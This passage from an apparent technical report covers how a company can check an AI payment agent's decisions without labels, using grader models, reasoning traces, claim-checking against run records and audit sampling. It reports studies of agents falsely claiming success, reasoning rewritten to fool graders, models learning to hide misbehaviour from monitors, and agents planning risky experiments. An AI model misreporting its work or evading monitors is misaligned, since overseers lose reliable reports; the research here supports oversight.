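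Across five benchmarks, an average of 14.7% of verdicts were wrong in the half with the lowest risk scores, compared with 17.4% when the best of the simpler uncertainty measures was used to choose the half. The risk score also did better than those measures when at least 80% of the graders agreed. In one case the whole panel chose the wrong answer, but the risk score was high because the panel's preferences were extremely sensitive to changes in the conditions. An error that stays the same under every rewording would probably get a low risk score.

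### Estimating graders' errors without labels

A majority vote treats a careful grader and a careless one alike. The *Dawid–Skene model*, named after the statisticians who published it in 1979, estimates how reliable each grader is and weights its votes accordingly. It assumes that every decision has a hidden true status, right or wrong, and that each grader has its own error table, such as this one:

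| | Grader says "wrong" | Grader says "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Decision is wrong | 80% | 20% |
| Decision is right | 5% | 95% |

It also assumes that, once the true status is fixed, one grader's verdict gives no information about another's.

The calculation starts by guessing the correct verdict on each case, usually the majority verdict, and fills in each grader's error table as if the guesses were true. It then uses the tables to estimate the probability that each decision is wrong, giving reliable graders more influence, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. A grader that often disagrees with the others ends up with many errors in its table, so it can look unreliable for being right when most graders share a mistake.

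The independence assumption has a large effect. Let $\pi$ be the share of decisions that are wrong, and let grader $j$ have sensitivity $s_j$ and specificity $c_j$. If every grader flags a decision, the probability that it is wrong is

$$\frac{\pi \prod_j s_j}{\pi \prod_j s_j + (1 - \pi) \prod_j (1 - c_j)}$$

If 1% of releases are false and three graders each have the rates in the table above, a release that all three flag has a 98% chance of being false, provided their errors are independent. If the graders always give the same verdict, three flags are no more evidence than one, and the chance is 14%. The verdicts on that invoice can't show which case applies, because all three graders flag it in both.

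In Kohli's study, the Dawid–Skene model was right on 70.7% of the MNLI items, slightly below the majority vote's 72.0%. Its largest gain on any dataset was 0.8 points. Even weighting the graders by their measured accuracy, which requires labels, hardly helped.

The model also needs a lot of cases. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, notes that on a five-point scale each grader's table has 25 entries, so a few hundred items leave little data for each entry. Ahn's alternative uses the order of the ratings, and describes each grader with one number for reliability and four thresholds for how it uses the scale. On three benchmarks, its scores correlated better with human ratings than those of other standard methods. But it too assumes that graders err independently once the true quality is fixed. A right-or-wrong verdict needs a smaller table, but there is still too little data when errors are rare. If about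 five of 500 releases were false, the row for false releases in every grader's table would depend on those five.

Asking one grader ten times is cheaper than running ten graders, and the same kind of model can process the results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested whether this works. Seven open-weight models judged whether 250 answers matched a reference, ten times each under three prompts. On the 150 items with an even mix of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the formula for effective votes, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

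This correlation causes the standard model to overestimate the grader's accuracy. Suppose a grader approves 30% of wrong decisions. If its verdicts were independent, it would approve the same wrong decision ten times out of ten with probability $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, so the model treats a decision with ten approvals as right. But a grader that makes the same error on every run will often approve a wrong decision ten times, and the model counts those errors as correct verdicts.

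Zhang and Martinez tested 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, and the standard model underestimated the total error rate in every one. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted should have contained the measured value in about 40 of the 42 cases, but never did.

Their correction lets each item have its own chance of approval. For each wrong decision, the model draws that chance from a beta distribution with an average of 30%, instead of fixing it at 30%. One extra parameter, the correlation $\rho$, controls how widely these chances vary. With $\rho = 0.7$, the probability that a wrong decision gets ten approvals rises from six in a million to about 14%, so unanimous approval no longer counts as proof that a decision is right. On the evenly mixed items, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time.

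The method needs at least five verdicts per item to estimate the correlation reliably, and it fails if repeated verdicts never differ, because extra runs then add no information. It also assumes that the grader approves right decisions more often than wrong ones. When those two approval rates are close, adding some labels improves the estimate of the overall error rate but not the verdicts on individual cases. The corrected model can therefore help a company estimate how many of its releases are false, but it can't reliably identify which ones.

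### What disagreement can prove

All these methods assume something about how graders err. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) examines what can be concluded from the verdicts alone. If two graders disagree about a case that has one correct verdict, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree on everything, no possible combination of scores is ruled out.

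A single grader marks ten decisions as right or wrong, and an evaluator wants to know how many were truly wrong, how many of those the grader caught, and how many right decisions it recognised. Before the grader answers, these three numbers have 286 possible combinations. Once it has marked four decisions as wrong and six as right, only 35 are possible. For example, the grader can't have caught three of seven wrong decisions and recognised only one right decision. Five of its six "right" verdicts would then be mistakes, so it would have caught only two of the seven. But the 35 combinations still include all ten verdicts being correct and all ten being mistaken.

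A second grader makes stronger conclusions possible. Suppose graders A and B both check 500 releases, and A flags 20 as false while B flags 80. Their totals differ by 60, so they must have made at least 60 errors between them, whatever the true number of false releases is. Comparing individual cases can raise this minimum. If 15 releases were flagged by both graders, then A flagged 5 that B didn't, and B flagged 65 that A didn't. One of the graders must be wrong in each of these 70 cases, so at least one grader made 35 or more errors.

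The company can use this to detect an inaccurate grader without labels. If it requires every grader to be right on at least 95% of cases, a grader may make at most 25 errors in 500, and at least one of these two makes more. The verdicts don't show which one, but if the company has other evidence that false releases are rare, it is more likely to be B.

Corrada-Emmanuel builds similar alarms for graders that compare two answers and can also declare a tie. In one set of 25 comparisons, GPT-4 declared three ties. If eight were truly ties, it recognised at most three of them, so it would fail a requirement to get half of each category right. This result depends on the assumed number of ties, so an evaluator has to repeat the calculation for other possible answer keys.

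The alarm tests the graders, not the payment agent. Even if the graders disagree on 70 releases, the number of false releases could be anywhere from 0 to 500 unless something limits how often the graders were wrong when they agreed. The absence of an alarm also doesn't show that the graders are reliable, since two graders that approve all 500 releases may share the agent's mistakes.

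## Whether the agent's reasoning text signals a correct decision

An agent usually writes something about each decision, but this text can be clear and well organised and still misstate the facts. A company without an answer key may therefore be misled if it treats the text as evidence that the decision was correct. Suppose the agent releases payment on an invoice for 100 chairs when the receipt lists only 90. It might explain: "The order and the receipt both list 100 chairs, the price is within tolerance and I found no duplicate, so I am releasing the payment."

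*Reasoning text* is anything an agent writes about how it reached a decision. Collecting it takes almost no extra work because the agent produces it anyway. Its value as evidence about the decision depends on when the agent wrote it and what the company uses it for.

### Traces, summaries and case notes

Many models write out lengthy reasoning, called a *chain of thought* or *trace*, before they answer. Each word a model generates depends on the words before it, so the trace can influence the decision.

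Companies often can't read the agent's reasoning trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead. A summary can leave out the step where the agent went wrong, and someone who has only the summary won't know it's missing.

The agent writes the note for the case file after it has decided, so the note can't have influenced the decision. A model can also write a note for a decision it didn't make. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, one DeepSeek model wrote justifications for answers that another had given, including wrong ones. An auditor who reads a sensible note therefore learns only that a model could write one for that decision.

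Reasoning text is *faithful* if it reflects what caused the decision and *valid* if its steps establish the conclusion, and it can be one without the other. Suppose an agent releases every invoice from suppliers it recognises, and then writes out a correct three-way match for a delivery that arrived in full. The text is valid and the decision is right, but the text is unfaithful, and the agent will also release that supplier's next invoice even if ten chairs are missing from the delivery. Two separate questions are whether good text tends to accompany right decisions and whether reading it makes graders and reviewers more accurate.

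### What caused the decision

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a plausible explanation can omit something that influenced the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues studied when a model settles on its answer, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step of a trace, they estimated from the model's internal state the probability it gave to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once this passed 30%. They then checked whether the written text had reached that answer yet.

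The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% for one model on planning questions to 92% for another on a broad knowledge test. In 58% of the mismatches the researchers classified, the internal estimate had already stabilised while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation. Much of this extra text seems not to have affected the answer, since replacing it changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

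These results concern when a model settles on an answer, and a model that settles early could still explain its reasons honestly. The method also requires the correct answer and access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model can't apply it to unlabelled invoices. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat long deliberation as a sign that the agent seriously considered holding the payment.

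Sometimes an agent's reasoning trace contradicts its final answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B a question and then challenged its answer eight times without offering new evidence. In one case, when a user asked "Are you sure?", the model worked through the question again and concluded that option C was right, but answered D.

On two sets of multiple-choice questions, in the round when the model's answer first changed from correct to wrong, its trace still ended in the right answer about half the time (95% interval 39% to 62% on the first set). With reasoning mode switched off, it did so 13% to 15% of the time. But reasoning cut the share of questions on which the model gave way, from 30% to 12% on one set and from 37% to 18% on the other.

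A payment agent could face similar pressure from a supplier who keeps emailing about an overdue invoice. If the company can see the trace, it can compare the trace's conclusion with the agent's action and pass any mismatch to a person. Letting the trace overrule the answer automatically is riskier. When the researchers regenerated answers to match the trace, they spoiled more answers than they corrected, because a trace written under pressure also contains the challenger's suggestion.

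An evaluator can test an agent's stated reason without access to the model's internals. If the agent writes that it released an invoice because the receipt lists 100 chairs, the evaluator can change the receipt to 90 in a test copy and run the case again. If the agent still releases the invoice, it was not relying on the receipt in the way it described. The evaluator can also change something the agent never mentioned, such as the supplier's name. If the decision changes, the explanation probably left out a cause. Both tests need several runs because the agent's decision may vary even when the records stay the same.

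### Whether the steps justify the answer

Reasoning written in ordinary prose is hard to check automatically for validity. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using synthetic arithmetic puzzles, which give a program access to every quantity and the other quantities it depends on. They trained a small model, about the size of GPT-2, on correct solutions with up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty, including levels beyond those in its training.

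| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Almost a third of the model's correct answers to the hardest problems came with an invalid reasoning trace, even though the model had been shown only valid solutions and had no incentive to hide anything. Of those 750 invalid traces, 384 were well formed and had correct arithmetic. Nearly all of these 384 used the wrong quantity in at least one step, an error the checking program could find only by comparing the trace with the problem.

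A payment agent could make the same kind of mistake by reading the quantity on the order twice and never using the receipt. If all 100 chairs ordered arrived, the agent correctly pays and its explanation contains no wrong number, but if only 90 arrived, it pays for ten missing chairs. An invalid explanation is worth investigating even when the decision was right, because the same fault may cause an error on another invoice.

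Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged solutions, in one version scrambling roughly the first 30% of each. None of the traces from that model passed the validity check, but it solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model that gave answers without working. Written working can therefore help a model reach the right answer even when it isn't a valid argument for that answer.

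Another model learned to write out the solution to an unrelated problem before answering. It answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, mostly because it did well on short ones. The model that showed no working scored 88%, so the irrelevant text did not help.

The researchers caution against extrapolating from small models and synthetic puzzles to the most capable systems. A modern agent may well write valid explanations for far more complicated invoices, but a company that has checked the explanations for routine invoices shouldn't assume those for unusual ones are equally sound.

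### Whether a good explanation predicts a right decision

*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) found no clear correlation between accuracy and one aspect of reasoning quality, the coherence of the text. With such a correlation, even unfaithful or invalid text could have been useful for judging decisions. The study measured coherence with a small classifier that looked for contradictions between consecutive sentences. Seven models answered 975 questions from four sets, and across the 28 combinations of model and question set the correlation was −0.083, which is indistinguishable from zero. Phi-2, a small model, had the most coherent text of the seven and the lowest accuracy, at 43%.

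This comparison can't show whether a single model's coherent answers are more often right than its incoherent ones. The scoring also favours terse models, because a one-sentence answer automatically counts as fully coherent. Still, the comparison suggests that a company shouldn't choose between two agents by how coherent their explanations are.

Longer reasoning isn't necessarily more careful. In the customer-service runs Advani examined, Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate of eight model families. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 13%. Qwen's reasoning in runs where it falsely claimed success averaged 1,274 characters, compared with 486 for other models. This longer text contained arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks on whether it had.

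A quality score may reveal little even when it really is related to correctness. Suppose the hypothetical company defines a tidy explanation as one that covers the match in order and doesn't contradict itself. In a labelled sample, tidy explanations accompany 95% of right releases and 85% of wrong ones. If 1% of releases are wrong, the error rate among tidy cases is

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{tidy}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.85}{0.01 \times 0.85 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.9\%$$

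For the month's 9,500 releases, the numbers are:

| Explanation | Right releases | Wrong releases | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 8,935 | 81 | 9,016 | 0.9% |
| Untidy | 470 | 14 | 484 | 2.9% |
| Total | 9,405 | 95 | 9,500 | 1.0% |

The risk of error is 0.9% when the explanation is tidy, compared with 1% overall. Untidy explanations are more useful, because reviewing all 484 cases that have them would uncover 14 false releases, while a random sample of 484 would contain about five. But the other 81 false releases have tidy explanations. The error rate among tidy cases would fall to 0.1% only if no more than about 9% of false releases had tidy explanations.

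The signal would also weaken if the company adjusted the agent's instructions until its explanations looked better. Tidy text might then accompany 95% of wrong releases as well, and tidiness would reveal nothing. (A signal that ignores the wording may work better. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, separated right from wrong traces using only word-by-word probabilities, but they needed correct answers to train their method.)

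### How explanations affect model graders

A model grader that reads the agent's reasoning has more to work with, but it may also be easier to persuade. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had graders judge the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. They used 500 questions from each of several sets. The table shows the share of wrong answers that four of the graders passed on a set of factual questions. (Tu and colleagues report these errors as shares of all answers, so the figures here are conversions.)

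| Grader | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, without reasoning | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

DeepSeek and Claude caught more errors when they read reasoning written by the weaker Qwen3-8B, but the share of right answers that Claude rejected also rose from 9% to 44%. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all the graders passed far more wrong answers, probably because its reasoning looked plausible even when it was wrong. These graders are no longer the best available, and they had to give a verdict without reasoning first. A current grader might be misled less often, but a current agent might also write more persuasive text.

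Showing a grader the agent's reasoning can raise its overall accuracy while making it pass more wrong answers. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of arithmetic problems correctly. When the same model graded those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its agreement with the answer key from 75% to 95%. But it then passed 99% of all answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without the reasoning. A payment grader's overall accuracy could rise in the same way, since 99% of the releases it checks are right.

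Graders also respond to how smoothly the text reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of a year, at the start of the reasoning. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 49% to 18%. Putting the statements at the end lowered the pass rate only to 39%.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested whether an agent's reasoning could mislead graders that also had its actions and screenshots. The study used 800 runs by agents working on websites, with nine models as graders. The researchers rewrote only the reasoning, so that it described progress the agents had not made. The share of failed runs that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V passed then rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, it rose by only about 7.5 points. Telling graders not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase to 3 points for those two models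 and from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o.

Removing the reasoning entirely lowered the share of real successes that graders recognised by up to 13 percentage points, probably because the reasoning had helped them interpret the actions.

The researchers wrote that text to mislead, and nothing in particular would lead an ordinary payment agent to do the same. Advani found a similar weakness with unaltered text, testing how well five graders, each with several prompts, could tell false claims of success from real ones. The best combination ranked a false success as more doubtful than a real one 64% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Giving that grader the full task specification didn't help. The 10% of runs it rated most suspicious included only 13% of the false successes. These cases are especially hard for a grader that relies on wording, because Advani selected failures in which the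 agent confidently claimed success.

The graders also rated failed runs as less successful when the agent admitted failure than when it falsely claimed success. An agent that reports its problems could therefore get a worse grade than one that hides them.

A sensible precaution is to have the grader judge the invoice from the records before it sees the agent's explanation. After reading the explanation, the grader can change its verdict only if it cites a record that supports the change. The grader can still use the explanation to find evidence, and the company can count how often the explanation alone would have changed a verdict.

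### How explanations affect reviewers

People may be persuaded in much the same way. The 2025 review *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* warns that users can mistake a polished style for reliability.

Palod and colleagues tested how different explanations affect people who can't check an AI's answer. They recruited high school graduates to judge AI answers, half of them wrong, to difficult science and mathematics problems. Each person judged eight answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from other figures in the paper.

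| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Justification written afterwards | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

The paper concludes that traces and justifications persuade people without informing them. That seems too strong for traces, because people who saw them accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. Each group made only about 100 judgments of each kind, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

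The share of wrong answers accepted matters most for a payment reviewer, and it was lowest when participants saw arguments for and against an answer. The company could easily try the same approach by having the agent write the best case against each release. For the chair invoice, that case might include the ten missing chairs. Participants found this format most helpful on problems they didn't think they could solve, while traces and summaries helped more on familiar ones. New staff might therefore benefit more than experienced clerks.

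Some faults are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario, and to report whether it contained an error. Some explanations were sound and others had a planted fault.

| Fault in the explanation | Share of readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
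| None | 16% |
| Missing premise or step | 39% |
| Invented detail | 66% |
| Contradiction | 69% |

Readers missed about 60% of the omissions, and AI models given the same task were also worst at detecting omissions. Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error, although it didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. Their trust was linked mostly to whether they agreed with the AI's verdict.

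Moral judgments are very different from accounts payable, where a written procedure lists what an explanation should cover. But omissions are a natural way for a payment note to mislead. An agent can accurately describe the order, the price and the bank account without mentioning that it never opened the goods receipt. A reviewer who expects most invoices to be fine could easily miss the omission.

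### Mistakes that the text can reveal

Reasoning text is most useful when the agent describes its own mistake. In the *TRACE* example, the agent followed an outdated threshold of $50,000, and its decision to release the invoice doesn't show a reviewer what went wrong. If the agent writes "the invoice is under $50,000, so the standard process applies", a reviewer who knows that the limit is now $25,000 can spot the error and find the instruction that caused it. If it writes "I found no goods receipt, so I assumed the chairs had arrived", the reviewer knows to look for the receipt.

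An agent's statements that something is missing or unverified are better evidence than its reassuring ones. An agent can write "everything matches" about any invoice, but it has little reason to say a receipt is missing unless it failed to find one. The company can search traces and notes for words such as "assume", "missing" and "unable to verify" and check the cases it finds, but the absence of these words doesn't mean a release is safe.

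AI safety researchers also read traces to look for misconduct. Puduppully and colleagues accept that this can be useful even when traces are imperfect. They describe an August 2026 investigation by METR and Redwood Research in which the raw traces of a large group of agents contained plans to recruit other agents into risky experiments. They also cite Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggle to evade monitoring when they need written reasoning to do the task. This finding may apply more to splitting a partial delivery across several invoices than to matching one simple invoice, which an agent could probably do with little or no written reasoning.

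Training an agent to produce text that satisfies a monitor can remove this advantage. *Gaming the Judge* cites research by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which models trained this way learned to misbehave without revealing it in their reasoning. If the company wants the agent to keep mentioning missing documents, it shouldn't penalise the agent for mentioning them.

### Checking each claim against the run record

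A company can make better use of an agent's note by checking its claims against the run record. An evaluator splits the note into factual claims, looks for the entry relevant to each one, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence.

Suppose the chairs cost $200 each on the order and $206 on the invoice, within the company's 10% tolerance. The agent releases the payment, and its note contains four claims:

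| Claim in the note | What the run record contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The price is within tolerance | The order lists $200, so the invoice is 3% over | Supported |
| The receipt lists 100 chairs | The receipt lookup returned 90 | Contradicted |
| A duplicate search found nothing | No duplicate search | No evidence |
| The bank account matches the one on file | The supplier lookup returned the same account | Supported |

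The contradicted claim is enough to stop the payment. The missing search doesn't show that the invoice is a duplicate, but a clerk or a program can run the search before the payment is made. The note might be tidy, and someone who read only the note would miss both faults.

A program can do most of this checking if the agent fills in a form instead of writing freely. Each field would hold a value, such as the quantity received, and the identifier of the tool call that returned it. The program then looks up that call and compares the values. The payment software has to create the run record, because an agent that invents a search for duplicates in its note could also invent one in a log it writes. The record also needs to include the data each tool returned, because a list of calls alone would not reveal that the agent opened the receipt but misread it.

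If the agent writes prose, a language model has to extract the claims, and it may miss or misread some. But whether a receipt lists 100 chairs is a much narrower question than whether a payment decision is correct. Kumar and colleagues found that graders judge claims far better when they can see the sources. Advani recommends direct comparisons with the system's state for high-stakes work, and *Gaming the Judge* also calls for graders that verify claims against observable evidence. A company would still have to measure how often its own checks are right.

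**Omissions need a separate check.** An agent's note can leave out the receipt even if every claim in it is true. The evaluator should look in the note for each fact the procedure requires. If the note is a form, a missing fact leaves an empty field, which a program won't miss, though a tired reader might.

**Evaluators need the current policy to check claims about policy.** The outdated $50,000 threshold would match the agent's instructions in its run record, so only a comparison with the company's current rules would reveal that the limit had changed. The evaluator should also separate this kind of error from harmless ones, such as writing $205 instead of $206 when both prices are within tolerance.

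A labelled sample can show how closely failed claims correlate with wrong decisions. Suppose the company finds a material contradiction or an unsupported claim in 40% of wrong releases and 1% of right ones. Among 9,500 releases, the check would flag about 132, of which 38 (29%) would be wrong. Reviewing these would take far less time than reviewing the 484 untidy explanations and would uncover almost three times as many errors. The check would miss the other 57 wrong releases because every material claim in their notes matches the record, as with the consultant who billed 100 hours after working 60.

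## Choosing which decisions people should review

Checking the agent's notes against the run record still misses 57 of the 95 false releases. To catch some of these, such as the invoice from the consultant who billed 100 hours after working 60, someone has to phone the manager who commissioned the work. The company can't do this for all 9,500 releases, so it has to choose which ones to check. That choice affects which errors it finds and what it can conclude about the releases it doesn't check.

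### Releases that nobody investigates

The simplest policy is to investigate only the invoices the agent holds. In the hypothetical company, this reveals all 150 false holds and none of the 95 false releases.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this selective-labels problem at a company that made small loans, where only approved borrowers had a repayment record. D'Amour could therefore check whether an AI system was right to reject a loan that officers had approved, but not whether it was right to approve one they had rejected.

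With invoices, the company lacks information about the ones the agent released, because staff investigate only the ones it held. Suppose a new version of the agent would release 40 invoices that the old version held, and hold 80 that the old version released. Staff have already investigated the 40, so the company knows which of those releases would be wrong. Anywhere from none to all of the 80 holds could be justified, and the company would have to investigate those invoices to find out.

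Statisticians sometimes fill such gaps by assuming that unlabelled cases resemble labelled ones with the same recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions. The recorded features must explain which cases were labelled, apart from randomness, and every kind of case must have had some chance of being labelled. The payment agent violates the second condition because the invoices it releases are never investigated. A random audit of releases meets both conditions because the company sets the chance of selection.

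The selection has to be random. If staff pick 300 releases themselves and find three false ones, the other 9,200 could still contain any number of errors, because staff may have picked unusually easy or unusually suspicious invoices. AUASB's *ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2009), an Australian auditing standard that follows the international one, warns against avoiding items that are difficult to locate. Random selection keeps a busy clerk from skipping a release because its delivery note is missing.

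The company should also draw some holds at random for careful review, since clerks who clear holds without much thought produce poor labels. By reviewing a random 100 of the 500 holds, it could estimate the share of false holds (30%) to within eight or nine percentage points.

### How many releases to check

Suppose a share $p$ of releases are false. A randomly chosen release is correct with probability $1 - p$, so $n$ of them are all correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the company wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a clean sample when the error rate is $p$, it needs

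$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Error rate to rule out | Releases to review, all correct | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 hours |

Because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3, the required sample size is close to $3/p$ when errors are rare. The total number of releases hardly matters. Allowing for a total of only 9,500 lowers the first figure from 299 to 294, and a company with ten times as many releases would still need about 299.

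A random sample can contain no errors even when the agent has made many. At the hypothetical company, where the true error rate is 1%, a random sample of 300 releases would miss all 95 bad invoices in about one month in twenty. A good agent would also often fail a test that required a sample with no errors. If only 0.5% of its releases were false, it would pass just 22% of the time.

Reviewers usually find a few errors. If they find three in 300, the best estimate is 95 false releases a month, with a 95% interval of about 20 to 275. This *exact interval* is calculated from the probability of each possible count instead of a bell-curve approximation. The company could pool ten months of samples to get 3,000 reviews, but the combined estimate would describe the current agent only if the agent, its instructions and its mix of invoices had stayed much the same.

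CMS, which runs the US Medicare insurance programme, audits its payments with random samples. Each year it draws about 37,500 claims, and an independent contractor checks whether Medicare should have paid them. An earlier version of the audit used about 6,000 claims, which was enough for a national error rate but not for separate rates by contractor or type of service. The payment company would have the same difficulty, because a sample of 300 might include only ten consulting invoices. The Medicare audit also covers both payments and denials. According to a manual from CMS (2026), it tests whether contractors were right to pay or deny each claim.

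### Reviewing suspicious releases more often

The company can get a better estimate from the same 300 reviews if it has some idea where the errors are. Suppose it runs a model grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity over all the releases. As before, the grader flags about 546 of them, including 76 of the 95 false ones.

*Stratified sampling* means dividing the cases into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. The company multiplies the error rate in each sample by the size of the group and adds up the results. If group $j$ contains $N_j$ releases and has an error rate of $p_j$, and reviewers check $n_j$ of them, the estimate has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of about

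$$\sqrt{\sum_j \frac{N_j^2 S_j^2}{n_j}}, \quad \text{where } S_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}$$

Here $S_j$ measures how much the releases in a group differ from one another. For a fixed total number of reviews, the standard error is smallest when the number in each group is proportional to $N_j S_j$, a rule called Neyman allocation.

| | Releases | False releases | Error rate | $S_j$ | $N_j S_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
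| Flagged | 546 | 76 | 13.9% | 0.346 | 189 |
| Unflagged | 8,954 | 19 | 0.2% | 0.046 | 412 |

The flagged group gets 189/601 of the 300 reviews, or 94, and the unflagged group gets the other 206. Unflagged releases get about two thirds of the reviews, even though almost all of them are correct, because there are 16 times as many of them, while flagged releases vary only 7.5 times as much. With so many unflagged releases, a small mistake in estimating their error rate has a large effect on the total.

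Other splits show how much the choice matters:

| How the company uses 300 reviews | Standard error of the estimated number of false releases | Errors reviewers should expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all releases | 55 | 3 |
| 17 flagged, 283 unflagged (in proportion to size) | 52 | 3 |
| 94 flagged, 206 unflagged | 35 | 14 |
| 150 flagged, 150 unflagged | 37 | 21 |
| 250 flagged, 50 unflagged | 59 | 35 |

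A random draw would need about 740 reviews to match the best split. The last row finds the most errors but gives the worst estimate, so the company has to decide how much it cares about each. If it mainly wants to stop bad payments, it should review the flagged releases first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) adds that the probability of an error shouldn't be the only consideration, because the cost of the error, the cost of the review and the reviewer's ability to fix the problem matter too. A suspicious $60,000 payment due tomorrow comes before a slightly more suspicious one for $80. (Sending live cases to people is a separate decision from auditing a sample, and has its own section.)

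The grader that forms the groups doesn't have to be accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the estimate is right on average even if the score tracks correctness badly, because the score is used only to divide the cases into groups. If the grader were useless and flagged 546 releases at random, the standard error of the 94–206 split would rise only from 55 to 62.

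Choi and colleagues tested this by grouping answers according to the confidence that models reported in them. They took 8,000 answers that GPT-5.5 had given to exam questions, of which 80.5% were right, and simulated thousands of audits in which reviewers saw the correct answer for only a few. With 200 reviews split equally among the confidence groups, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points. Splitting them in proportion to the size of each group reduced it to 2.5, and the best possible split to 2.4. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8, so an equal split was worse than not dividing the answers. Most of the answers were in one or two large groups, and the equal split wasted reviews on the small ones. In the payment example, an equal split works well because most of the errors are in the small group. No single split suits every workflow,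 so the company should calculate the best one for its own.

The gains can also be modest. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) combined human reviews with model ratings. In its example, varying the share of human reviews between two groups reduced the number of human reviews needed by at most 12.9%. The reduction was largest when the model predicted human ratings well in one group and poorly in the other.

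### Planning the split and reporting the result

The best split depends on error rates that the company doesn't know yet. It could use last month's rates or start with a small pilot. Choi and colleagues first review ten cases from each group. A pilot of ten unflagged releases will almost certainly contain no errors, and an estimated error rate of zero would imply that the group needs no more reviews. To avoid this, they add half an error and one review to each group's pilot counts, which turns zero in ten into $0.5/11$, or 4.5%.

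Suppose the pilot finds one error among the ten flagged releases and none among the ten unflagged. By this method, the company assigns 25 of its remaining 280 reviews to flagged releases and 255 to unflagged ones. The standard error is then about 45, because such a small pilot greatly overestimates the unflagged error rate, but this is still better than 55 for a random draw. The company shouldn't just pool the pilot with the later reviews, since the pilot's results influenced how many later reviews each group got. Choi and colleagues count the pilot's errors directly and use only the later sample to estimate the errors in the rest of each group.

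The company has the same problem with zeros when it reports its result. Among 206 unflagged releases, it should expect to find 0.4 errors, so it will find none about 65% of the time. Each error it finds adds about 43 to the estimated total, because each reviewed release represents 43 others.

Suppose the reviewers find 13 errors among the 94 flagged releases and none among the 206 unflagged ones. The estimate is 76 false releases. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 37 to 114, but it assumes the unflagged group has no errors. An exact calculation, with a 2.5% risk of being too low, gives an upper limit of 159 false releases in that group, even though the sample of 206 contained none. The same calculation gives a limit of 123 for the flagged group, so the company can be 95% confident only that the total is below about 282.

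Adding two limits like this is cautious, and better methods exist, but the result is no lower than the 275 from a plain random sample with three errors. Stratified sampling makes the estimate more accurate on average, but a strong guarantee about errors the grader missed requires reviewing more unflagged releases.

Strata can also ensure that people review rare kinds of case. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) sorted written instructions for agents into categories of about 5,000 to 247,000 instructions. The researchers sampled roughly equal numbers from each category, then weighted the results by its true size. A payment company could do the same for new suppliers or foreign currencies, which might hardly appear in a random sample.

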